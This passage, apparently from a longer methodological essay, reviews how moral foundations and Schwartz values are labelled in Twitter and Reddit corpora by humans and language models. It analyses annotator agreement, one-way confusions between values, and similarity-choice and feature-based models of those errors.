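*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) presents 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. At least three of thirteen trained undergraduates read each tweet and labelled it with any of the ten virtues and vices, or as non-moral.

Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, did the same for 16,123 comments from twelve Reddit forums about US politics, French politics and everyday life. They trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then chose the best five to do most of the labelling. Again, at least three people labelled each comment.

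*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reports annotators' agreement on each foundation, using a version of kappa that adjusts for how rare a label is. For yes-or-no labels, this kappa equals twice the observed agreement minus one.

| Foundation | Twitter | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Authority | 0.52 | 0.78 |
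| Purity | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The adjustment behind these figures inflates agreement on rare labels. On Reddit, the three rarest foundations have the three highest scores. Purity's 0.83 means that two annotators gave the same answer for 91.5% of comments, and that answer was nearly always "no Purity here". A more extreme case is Authority in the Twitter corpus's Baltimore protest tweets, where annotators hardly ever applied the label to the same tweets. Adjusted agreement there is 0.85, while ordinary kappa is −0.01.

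### Dividing fairness, and morality that fits nowhere

The Reddit corpus follows a revision of the theory that splits Fairness into Equality, which covers equal treatment and equal outcomes, and Proportionality, which covers people getting what they deserve. The two can conflict. Someone who wants everybody to earn the same will object to larger raises for harder workers, but under the old scheme both views count as Fairness.

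Trager and colleagues show how the change affects the labels of six tweets from the older corpus. A tweet that tells police officers to treat everyone equally moves from Fairness to Equality, and a complaint about fraud by a phone company moves from Cheating to the vice of Proportionality. One of the six also loses its Harm label, and another, about crowds protesting a death in Baltimore, goes from non-moral to Proportionality. New definitions evidently also make people reconsider whether a text has moral content at all.

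Proportionality is hard to detect. Trager and colleagues' best classifier, a version of BERT, has an F1 of 0.58 for Equality but only 0.37 for Proportionality. Rarity can't be the main reason, because Loyalty and Purity are rarer and score higher, at 0.45 and 0.51. The classifier may often mistake Proportionality for Equality, but we can't confirm that from separate scores for each label.

The corpus also has a label for "thin" morality, which is praise or blame that doesn't refer to any foundation, as in "John is a good man." Without this label, an annotator has to call such a comment non-moral or guess a foundation, and two annotators who understand it the same way may choose differently. Such comments are common, with 2,414 labeled thin by majority vote, more than for any single foundation.

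Researchers who reuse the corpus don't always keep these distinctions. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) merges Equality and Proportionality again and counts thin morality as the absence of every foundation. It also accepts a label if a single annotator gave it, whereas Trager and colleagues require at least half. If one of three annotators sees Loyalty in a comment, a model that predicts Loyalty is correct only under the Mformer rule.

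### Foundations that compete for the same text

Neither corpus paper counts how often annotators choose one foundation in place of another. The best evidence is a remark in the coding guide by Hoover and colleagues. In some of their work, they also asked annotators to name the main foundation in a text. The annotators agreed well enough about whether a foundation was present, but far less about which was the main one. The guide therefore recommends separate yes-or-no labels, which is sensible but removes the question that would have revealed the confusions.

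The guide does describe several difficult cases:

- **Authority or Loyalty.** A text may clearly express Authority and perhaps Loyalty too, and annotators can't tell whether to add the second label.
- **Fairness or Purity.** Someone calls what is happening with abortion "reprehensible". A secular liberal might mean violations of women's rights, and a conservative Christian might mean the abortions themselves.
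- **Purity or Care.** Prayer suggests Purity, but a prayer for somebody's recovery also expresses Care.

So categories can be confused with each other even when they aren't neighbours on a circle. We can't use this theory to test whether neighbours are confused more often, because it doesn't specify which foundations are close.

Errors on posts like the abortion example could also lean in one direction. The post leaves out the author's reason, so annotators may supply their own. Of the thirteen Twitter annotators, ten described themselves as at least slightly liberal, and on average the group rated Purity as the least important foundation. If they tended to read such posts as Fairness, the reference labels would contain that bias. To prevent this, the guide tells annotators to rely on explicit signals rather than guesses about the author.

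As with the arguments, combining annotators' labels can make a disagreement look like two foundations in one text, because a label needs only half the votes. Among the election tweets, 61% of the majority labels from groups with an even number of annotators had exactly half the votes.

*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a small experiment on one such overlap. The paper presents 16 datasets from four theories of morals and values, and a prompt for labelling them. The researchers had a language model use this prompt to label the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure the theories' categories. One Fairness item in the moral foundations questionnaire is the statement that lawmakers' first principle should be to treat everyone fairly. The model gave it a probability of 1.00 for Fairness and 0.99 for Authority. When the researchers removed the government and its laws from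 the item but kept the fair treatment, the model no longer labelled it as Authority.

The model seems to have responded to the mention of an authority, although the item contains nothing about obeying it. The Russian study lacked this kind of rewriting, which tests a proposed cause by removing it. But the model added Authority here without dropping Fairness, so this is an overlap rather than a confusion.

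The same check found many more overlaps among Schwartz's values:

| Questionnaire | Categories | Items that fit more than one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral foundations | 5 | 4 of 30 |
| Morality as cooperation | 7 | 12 of 42 |
| Schwartz's values | 10 | 17 of 40 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that distinct items become harder to write as the number of categories grows. Schwartz's theory offers another explanation, because it arranges values in a circle where neighbours should overlap. An item about curiosity, for example, fits the neighbouring values Self-Direction and Stimulation. However, the cooperation questionnaire has no such circle, and it falls between the other two questionnaires in both its number of categories and its share of overlapping items. Three questionnaires are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

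### Missed moral content and wrong foundations

Skorski and Landowska compare three language models from 2024 and 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) with human annotators on both corpora and on a third corpus of news texts. They use a statistical model to estimate how likely each annotator is to miss a foundation or mark it wrongly, and from that how likely each text is to contain it, rather than taking the majority vote as correct. An annotator who rarely marks Purity wrongly therefore counts for more when they do mark it.

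On average, people miss 52.7% of the foundations present, while the language models miss 19.4%. People wrongly add a foundation to 10.1% of the texts that lack it, and the models do so in 16.1%. The table shows the Reddit results, with the three models averaged.

| Foundation | People miss | Models miss | People wrongly add | Models wrongly add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 42% | 8% | 5% | 13% |
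| Fairness | 41% | 26% | 9% | 25% |
| Loyalty | 52% | 9% | 5% | 22% |
| Authority | 57% | 17% | 5% | 17% |
| Purity | 55% | 18% | 4% | 8% |

We can't tell from these rates which foundation replaced which, because the researchers scored each foundation as a separate yes-or-no question. But a model can replace Fairness with another foundation only in a comment where it misses Fairness, so on average this happens in at most 26% of Fairness comments. For Care, the limit is 8%. In the Russian study, models replaced Universalism with Benevolence in 29.5% of cases, but there they had to pick one main value.

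Most of the models' errors come from labeling comments with foundations they don't express. If about 13% of comments express Care, as the majority votes suggest, the models would miss Care about 10 times in 1,000 comments and wrongly add it about 117 times. Some of those 117 comments have no moral content, and others express a different foundation, which the model may also have found.

It is still plausible that the models mistake Fairness for Care. Fairness is the foundation they miss most often on Reddit. On Twitter, they wrongly add Care to about 31% of the tweets without it, a far higher rate than for any other foundation. Counting the tweets where the models both miss Fairness and wrongly add Care would test this, and the researchers already have the answers needed for that count.

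The models overuse Care most on Twitter and Fairness most on Reddit. They overuse Purity least on both platforms.

On Reddit, people miss Loyalty, Authority and Purity more often than Care and Fairness. The Reddit annotators were mostly liberal, and the Twitter annotators cared least about these same three foundations. This fits the idea that people notice their own values in what they read. But the three foundations are also rarer on Reddit, which might make them easier to overlook, and the misses on Twitter fit the pattern less well.

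### Who decides what people missed?

The statistical model can count a foundation as present even if only one annotator marked it, which is how people can miss more than half of the moral content although people also supplied the labels. It also treats the language model under test as an additional annotator, so the language model's labels affect which answers count as correct.

The published rates allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose 10% of Reddit comments express Authority, and only one of three average annotators marks it in a particular comment. The probability that the comment expresses Authority is about 25%. If Claude also says yes, the probability rises to 61%, which means the two annotators who said no probably missed it. If Claude says no, it falls to 6%. An extra vote would matter less with more annotators per text, but most texts in these corpora have only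 three or four annotators.

Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to review posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people did. The expert agreed with the models in most cases. This is good evidence that people overlook some moral content, but it doesn't show how often the models are wrong in general, because the researchers chose only posts with this difference.

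One of their examples also looks less favourable to the model than they suggest. A commenter criticizes a therapist for telling a friend, apparently a client's wife, things she should have kept to herself. The comment calls this "immoral and extremely disrespectful", and Claude assigns all five foundations. Betrayed trust fits Loyalty, but Purity is a stretch, which Claude justifies by saying that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. The word "immoral" on its own would count as thin morality, a label the prompt didn't offer. If a model detects moral language but can choose only from the five foundations, it may assign several of them to be safe.

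### Asking about all five at once

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was much better at labeling Authority and Purity in the Reddit comments when they asked about all five foundations in one prompt instead of one at a time. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for Authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for Purity. Asking about one foundation at a time worked about as well if they also gave the model its answers for the other four.

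The researchers think the model uses the fact that some foundations tend to occur together. It might instead be using the contrast between them, ruling out Authority when Care fits better. Precision and recall would help tell these explanations apart, because co-occurrence should mainly help the model find more labels, while contrast should mainly remove wrong ones. The VKontakte experts also agreed more when they saw all ten values together.

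The advantage doesn't hold for every model. Trager and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt, without examples, on two other small models. Ministral-8B did better on six of the seven categories when it assigned all labels together, but Llama-3-8B did worse on six of the seven.

Adding definitions of the foundations to the MoVa prompt did not significantly improve results. But for the theory of morality as cooperation, the prompt with definitions did best on four of seven categories. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models may have been trained on less text about that theory. If so, leaving out definitions should cause the most confusion where a category's name is unfamiliar or misleading.

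### The same foundation in different words

People express the same moral foundation differently depending on the topic. In one tweet from the Twitter corpus, someone expresses Loyalty as "solidarity" with Black Lives Matter, followed by the hashtag #icantbreathe. In another, someone tells a US senator to be "a true patriot". A classifier trained to recognize Loyalty only from tweets like the first would probably miss the second. It might also associate the hashtag with Loyalty, and so apply that label instead of Harm to a tweet with the same hashtag about a man being choked.

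*What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (2023) describes a method for finding such differences. For each topic and moral category, it lists the words that most strongly lead a classifier to choose that category. Researchers can then compare the lists across the seven Twitter topics. They could similarly compare the words that signal nature or tradition in news.

The moral meaning of the same words can also vary with context. Hoover and colleagues warn that the name of Freddie Gray, whose death in police custody set off the Baltimore protests, probably has a very different moral relevance in tweets about Black Lives Matter than in tweets about All Lives Matter.

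Trager and colleagues tested how well classifiers transfer between the two corpora, using BERT, which is now an old model. A classifier trained on tweets found 81% of the Fairness tweets in the test set, while one trained on Reddit found 23%. When the Reddit classifier labeled a tweet Fairness, it was right 76% of the time, so its main fault was missing Fairness tweets. Different wording is probably one reason, but the Reddit classifier was also trained with separate Equality and Proportionality labels instead of a single Fairness label.

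When the classifier trained on Twitter was applied to Reddit, it found 44% of the Authority comments, but only 23% of its Authority labels were correct. Hoover and colleagues advise anyone studying a new topic to label some of its texts by hand and add them to the existing corpus for training.

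## What one-way errors show about overlap between values

In the Russian study, the language models mislabeled Universalism as Benevolence about ten times as often as the reverse, which Chetvergov and colleagues call a "one-way category collapse". This may mean that Benevolence contains Universalism, at least as the models apply these labels. If every text about humanity is also about kindness, but many texts about kindness are not about humanity, most errors should run in this direction.

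The written definitions suggest the opposite, though. Read literally, Universalism's "all people" includes neighbours, so helping a neighbour fits both values, while helping a stranger abroad fits only Universalism. That would make Universalism the larger category, and the errors should run from Benevolence to Universalism. The observed direction makes sense only if Benevolence means something like kindness in general.

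If Benevolence contains Universalism in that sense, readers who can mark any number of values should mark Benevolence for nearly every Universalism text, but Universalism for few Benevolence texts. Clear exceptions would be evidence against containment. For example, "The court gave prisoners back the right to vote" is about equality, and I doubt many readers would also call it kindness.

### Other ways to get a one-way error

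At least five other explanations can produce the same gap.

If a reader prefers the label Benevolence, renaming the label without changing its definition should change the number of errors. The reader would probably also overuse the label for other values, especially those that resemble Benevolence.

Universalism may also be harder to recognize because it is broader. It covers justice, tolerance and nature, so some of its texts are atypical and may look more like a neighbouring value. If so, the errors should come mainly from one part of Universalism. For example, readers might often assign Benevolence to texts about equal treatment but almost never to texts about forests. Sorting the 100 Universalism texts by the nineteen-value list would show whether this happens.

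One-way errors may also arise because readers associate certain details with one value. A bed for the night or a hot meal suggests Benevolence. Writers often use such acts to illustrate concern for everyone, but they rarely mention human rights when describing a kind neighbour, so readers mistake Universalism for Benevolence but not the reverse. If so, replacing "The clinic treats whoever comes in" with "The law gives everyone the same right to treatment" should remove most of the errors, although both sentences express Universalism.

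Allowing readers to mark only one value per text could by itself produce one-way errors. Suppose 40 of 100 Universalism texts also express Benevolence, while only 4 of 100 Benevolence texts also express Universalism. A reader who notices both values and picks one at random makes 20 errors in one direction and 2 in the other. These errors disappear if the reader can mark both values. If Universalism were contained in Benevolence, readers who could mark both would do so for nearly all the Universalism texts, rather than 40 of them.

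Finally, the researchers may have selected clearer texts for one value than for the other. Chetvergov and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring candidates for each value, with a limit on how many could come from one source. Some values had many more candidates than others, so their top 100 texts might be clearer and readers should misread them less often.

| Confusion | Candidates for the first value | Candidates for the second value | Value with clearer texts, if this explanation is right |
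| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism→Benevolence | 746 | 425 | Universalism |
| Tradition→Conformity | 1,746 | 981 | Tradition |
| Conformity→Security | 981 | 4,136 | Security |
| Security→Power | 4,136 | 936 | Security |

Only Conformity→Security runs in the direction this explanation predicts. Selection could still matter in other ways, since a high score from a labelling model doesn't guarantee a text is clear. A better test would be to repeat the study with texts that people wrote to express a given value.

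### How symmetric similarity produces one-way errors

Label preference deserves a closer look because it can interact with similarity. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce developed a model of this, called the similarity-choice model, to explain how people confuse things such as sounds or letters. It gives the probability that someone answers b when the correct answer is a:

P(b | a) = bias(b) × similarity(a, b) / sum over all answers c of [bias(c) × similarity(a, c)]

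The bias of an answer measures how readily the person gives it. Similarity is the same in both directions, so Universalism is as similar to Benevolence as Benevolence is to Universalism. Kornbrot lists this symmetry among the model's axioms, so it is an assumption rather than a finding from the errors.

Suppose the biases are 1 for Universalism, 3 for Benevolence and 1.5 for Security. Each value has a similarity of 1 to itself. Universalism and Benevolence have a similarity of 0.15, and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0.10. For a Universalism text, the three answers get weights of 1 × 1 = 1, 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 and 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. These add up to 1.6, so the probability of answering Benevolence is 0.45/1.6, or 28%. The same calculation for the other texts gives the following table.

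| Text | Answers Universalism | Answers Benevolence | Answers Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | 62.5% | 28.1% | 9.4% |
| Benevolence | 4.5% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| Security | 5.3% | 15.8% | 78.9% |

This nearly matches the invented matrix used to explain how confusions are counted, in which 30 Universalism texts were labeled Benevolence and 4 Benevolence texts were labeled Universalism. The similarities here are symmetric, and neither value contains the other.

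The language models in the Russian study may still prefer the label Benevolence, even though they wrongly chose it for only about 1.5% of the texts that expressed neither Benevolence nor Universalism. That low rate shows that they don't choose Benevolence regardless of the text. But in the model of similarity and bias, a bias multiplies similarity, so it has little effect on texts that don't resemble Benevolence. A bias of 3 and a similarity of 0.005, for example, would give an error rate of about 1.5%. The same bias could still decide many close calls about Universalism.

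### Testing the model with three values

If bias and symmetric similarity explain all the errors, the confusion rates have to satisfy a simple condition. Take any three values and multiply the rates around the cycle, such as Universalism→Benevolence, Benevolence→Security and Security→Universalism. Then do the same in the opposite direction. The two products should be equal:

P(B | U) × P(S | B) × P(U | S) = P(S | U) × P(B | S) × P(U | B)

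This holds because all the terms cancel when we substitute the formula above for each probability. Both sides contain each value's bias once, because each value is the wrong answer once. They also contain the same three similarities, since similarity is the same in both directions. The denominators match too, because each side uses one error from each kind of text.

For the same reason, the test works with raw counts even if a dataset has many more texts for one value than for another. Multiplying the Security row by ten multiplies both products by ten.

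In the invented matrix, the products are 30 × 6 × 6 = 1,080 and 10 × 14 × 4 = 560. One is almost twice the other, but the counts are small. The usual approximation for the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the six counts:

√(1/30 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/14 + 1/4) = 0.89

The logarithm of the ratio is 0.66, which is less than one standard error from zero. These counts are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 11. With the same error rates, the difference would be statistically significant only with about 700 texts per value, instead of 100.

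In the alternative version of the matrix, however, where the Security row is 18, 2, 80, the products are 3,240 and 80. Chance would produce a difference this large only about 4 times in 10,000, so bias and symmetric similarity can't plausibly explain those errors.

This test and the fixed-margin null model check the same thing when there are three values, but not when there are ten. The null model ignores similarity, so two values can be confused far more often than it predicts just because they are similar. The eight recurring confusions in the Russian study therefore show that some pairs are hard to separate, but not that their similarity is asymmetric.

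That study's published rates for Tradition→Conformity, Conformity→Security and their reverses lead to a rather extreme prediction. If the similarity-choice model is right, the ratio of Tradition→Security to Security→Tradition errors should be

(13.7 × 16.5) / (2.3 × 1.9) ≈ 52

The language models labeled 60.5% of Tradition texts correctly and another 13.7% as Conformity, so they labeled at most 25.8% as Security. Tradition should then make up no more than 0.5% of the answers on Security texts, or about 10 out of 2,000. A count well above that would be evidence against the model. Chetvergov and colleagues publish the counts for all 90 confusions, enough to check this and every other set of three values.

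Testing each language model separately would be better, because two models with different biases can each pass the test while their combined answers fail it. The standard error is also too small for pooled answers, because all the models read the same texts.

The similarity-choice model often fails in other fields. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested it on ten published confusion matrices and found systematic violations of the symmetry it requires. The model also implies that the odds of choosing one answer over another don't depend on the other categories. In two experiments in *Category biases arise from learning sets but not from choice sets*, people learned to sort items into three categories. Two categories were the same for everyone, but the third category's location varied, and this changed how people chose between the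 other two. Similarly, annotators who have learned nineteen values might divide texts between Tradition and Conformity differently from annotators who have learned ten.

### Similarity that depends on direction

Similarity itself may be asymmetric. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) points out that people say an ellipse is like a circle, not that a circle is like an ellipse. In one of his experiments, 66 of 69 students preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two other groups rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. On average, they gave higher ratings when asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

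Tversky explains this by treating each thing as a set of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, and f measures how much a set of features stands out, then the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ × f(A and B) − α × f(A but not B) − β × f(B but not A)

Shared features increase similarity, and distinctive features reduce it. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task. When people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so its distinctive features count more than b's (α is larger than β). If b has more prominent features than a, then a is more similar to b than b is to a. If Benevolence is the more prominent value, a Universalism text would therefore resemble Benevolence more than a Benevolence text resembles Universalism.

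Psychologists usually attribute asymmetric confusions to a preference for some answers, so Tversky and his colleague Yoav Cohen designed an experiment in which people didn't have to name what they saw. They briefly showed 32 people two letters, one after the other, and asked only whether the letters were the same. Participants knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. If the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time. If the standard was part of the other letter, they did so 12.4% of the time. A preference for one letter's name can't explain this difference.

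The cycle test can't make the same distinction. If the prominence of separate features simply adds up, Tversky's formula becomes

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β) × f(A and B) − α × f(A) − β × f(B)

The first term is the same in both directions, and each of the others depends on only one value. Each value in a cycle appears once as a and once as b, so the total similarity is the same in either direction around the cycle. If confusion rates increase exponentially with similarity, the products of the rates are also the same in both directions. A matrix can therefore pass the test either because readers prefer some labels or because some values are more prominent and similarity is asymmetric.

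A version of the letter experiment could help test whether the one-way errors come from a preference for the word "Benevolence." Readers would see a Universalism text and a Benevolence text, one of them serving as the standard, and say whether both express the same value. If their answers still depended on which text was the standard, that preference would be an unlikely explanation.

### Values that survey researchers had to merge

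Universalism and Benevolence are hard to separate in surveys too. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, analysed answers from 39,596 people in 20 countries to the European Social Survey. It measures the ten values with only 21 short portraits of people, two for each value and three for Universalism. The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates the underlying values from what the answers to their items have in common. Three pairs were so highly correlated that the analysis couldn't treat them as separate:

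| Merged pair | Estimated correlation | Countries with an estimate above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformity and Tradition | 0.97 | 10 |
| Universalism and Benevolence | 0.95 | 3 |
| Power and Achievement | 0.94 | 7 |

The figures are from *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?* (Knoppen and Saris, 2009). True correlations can't exceed 1, so estimates above 1 are a sign that the statistical model doesn't fit the items well.

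When Davidov and colleagues analysed each country separately, they merged 61 pairs of values, 59 of which were neighbours on the value circle. This supports the order of the circle, but not necessarily the claim that the merged values are the same. Another method, which maps the items by how differently people answer them, separated all ten values in 15 of the 20 countries.

Knoppen and Saris blame the choice of items. One of the two Power items is about being rich, and the other is about getting respect and having people do what one says. In Britain, their correlation was only 0.31, while their correlations with the Achievement items were 0.41 to 0.44. Factor analysis assumes that two items for the same value are related through that value. If the Power items reflect Power with a strength of 0.55, and the Achievement items reflect Achievement with a strength of 0.75, a correlation of 0.4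 between items requires

0.4 = 0.55 × 0.75 × correlation between the values

The correlation between the values must then be 0.97. Knoppen and Saris chose different items from the original 40-item questionnaire and found that the correlations need not be so high. For Power, they suggested combining the item about being in charge with one about making the decisions.

But a longer questionnaire isn't enough. In *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (2012), Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz found the same problems in the full set of 40 items. They proposed measuring 15 narrower values that are easier to tell apart, and suggested that the theory could distinguish even more.

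The nineteen-value version splits some broader values into narrower ones. The survey's Power items cover wealth and control over people, which are now separate values. One Tradition item is about being humble and modest, which now belongs to Humility. The three Universalism items are about equality, understanding people who are different, and nature, and each of these topics now has its own value.

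Mixed items can't be the whole explanation, though. The survey's Security items also combine two of the nineteen values, personal safety and a strong state, yet the researchers didn't have to merge Security with another value when they analysed all 20 countries together. Mixed items seem to make values hard to separate mainly when people answer a neighbouring value's items in much the same way.

### Why these overlaps are different

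A survey correlation between two values shows that people who consider one important tend to consider the other important as well. It doesn't show that the two are hard to tell apart, so the survey results don't confirm the confusions in texts, even though Universalism and Benevolence are both correlated in surveys and confused in texts. Taller people tend to have longer arms, but nobody confuses height with arm length. Similarly, Universalism and Benevolence could be highly correlated even if everyone understood the difference perfectly, because caring people often care about both. A correlation also has no direction, so it can't explain why one confusion is ten times as common as its reverse.

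There is some evidence that values that matter to the same people also tend to have similar meanings. When psychologists asked people in Britain and Brazil to rate how similar values are, or to arrange them on a screen with similar ones close together, the resulting maps broadly resembled the value circle. But the result depends partly on the task. When people sorted 57 specific values into piles, they mostly separated values that concern other people from values that concern oneself, and the four higher-order groups were no longer distinct.

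Values with similar meanings should be easier to confuse, because a small misunderstanding is enough to cause an error. For simpler things, similarity can even predict which errors people make. In *On the prediction of confusion matrices from similarity judgments* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1979), three people judged the similarity of visual displays of eight complex sounds. Their judgements predicted quite accurately how they would confuse the displays when identifying them.

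Texts about values are less predictable because one text can mention two values that have little in common, like the footballer's post about his old teacher. Readers who agree on what both values mean may still label it differently. Two values with very similar meanings can also cause few errors if the texts make the difference explicit. For example, if someone writes that she helped a stranger because every human being deserves help, readers are unlikely to confuse Universalism with Benevolence, even though the two are closely related.
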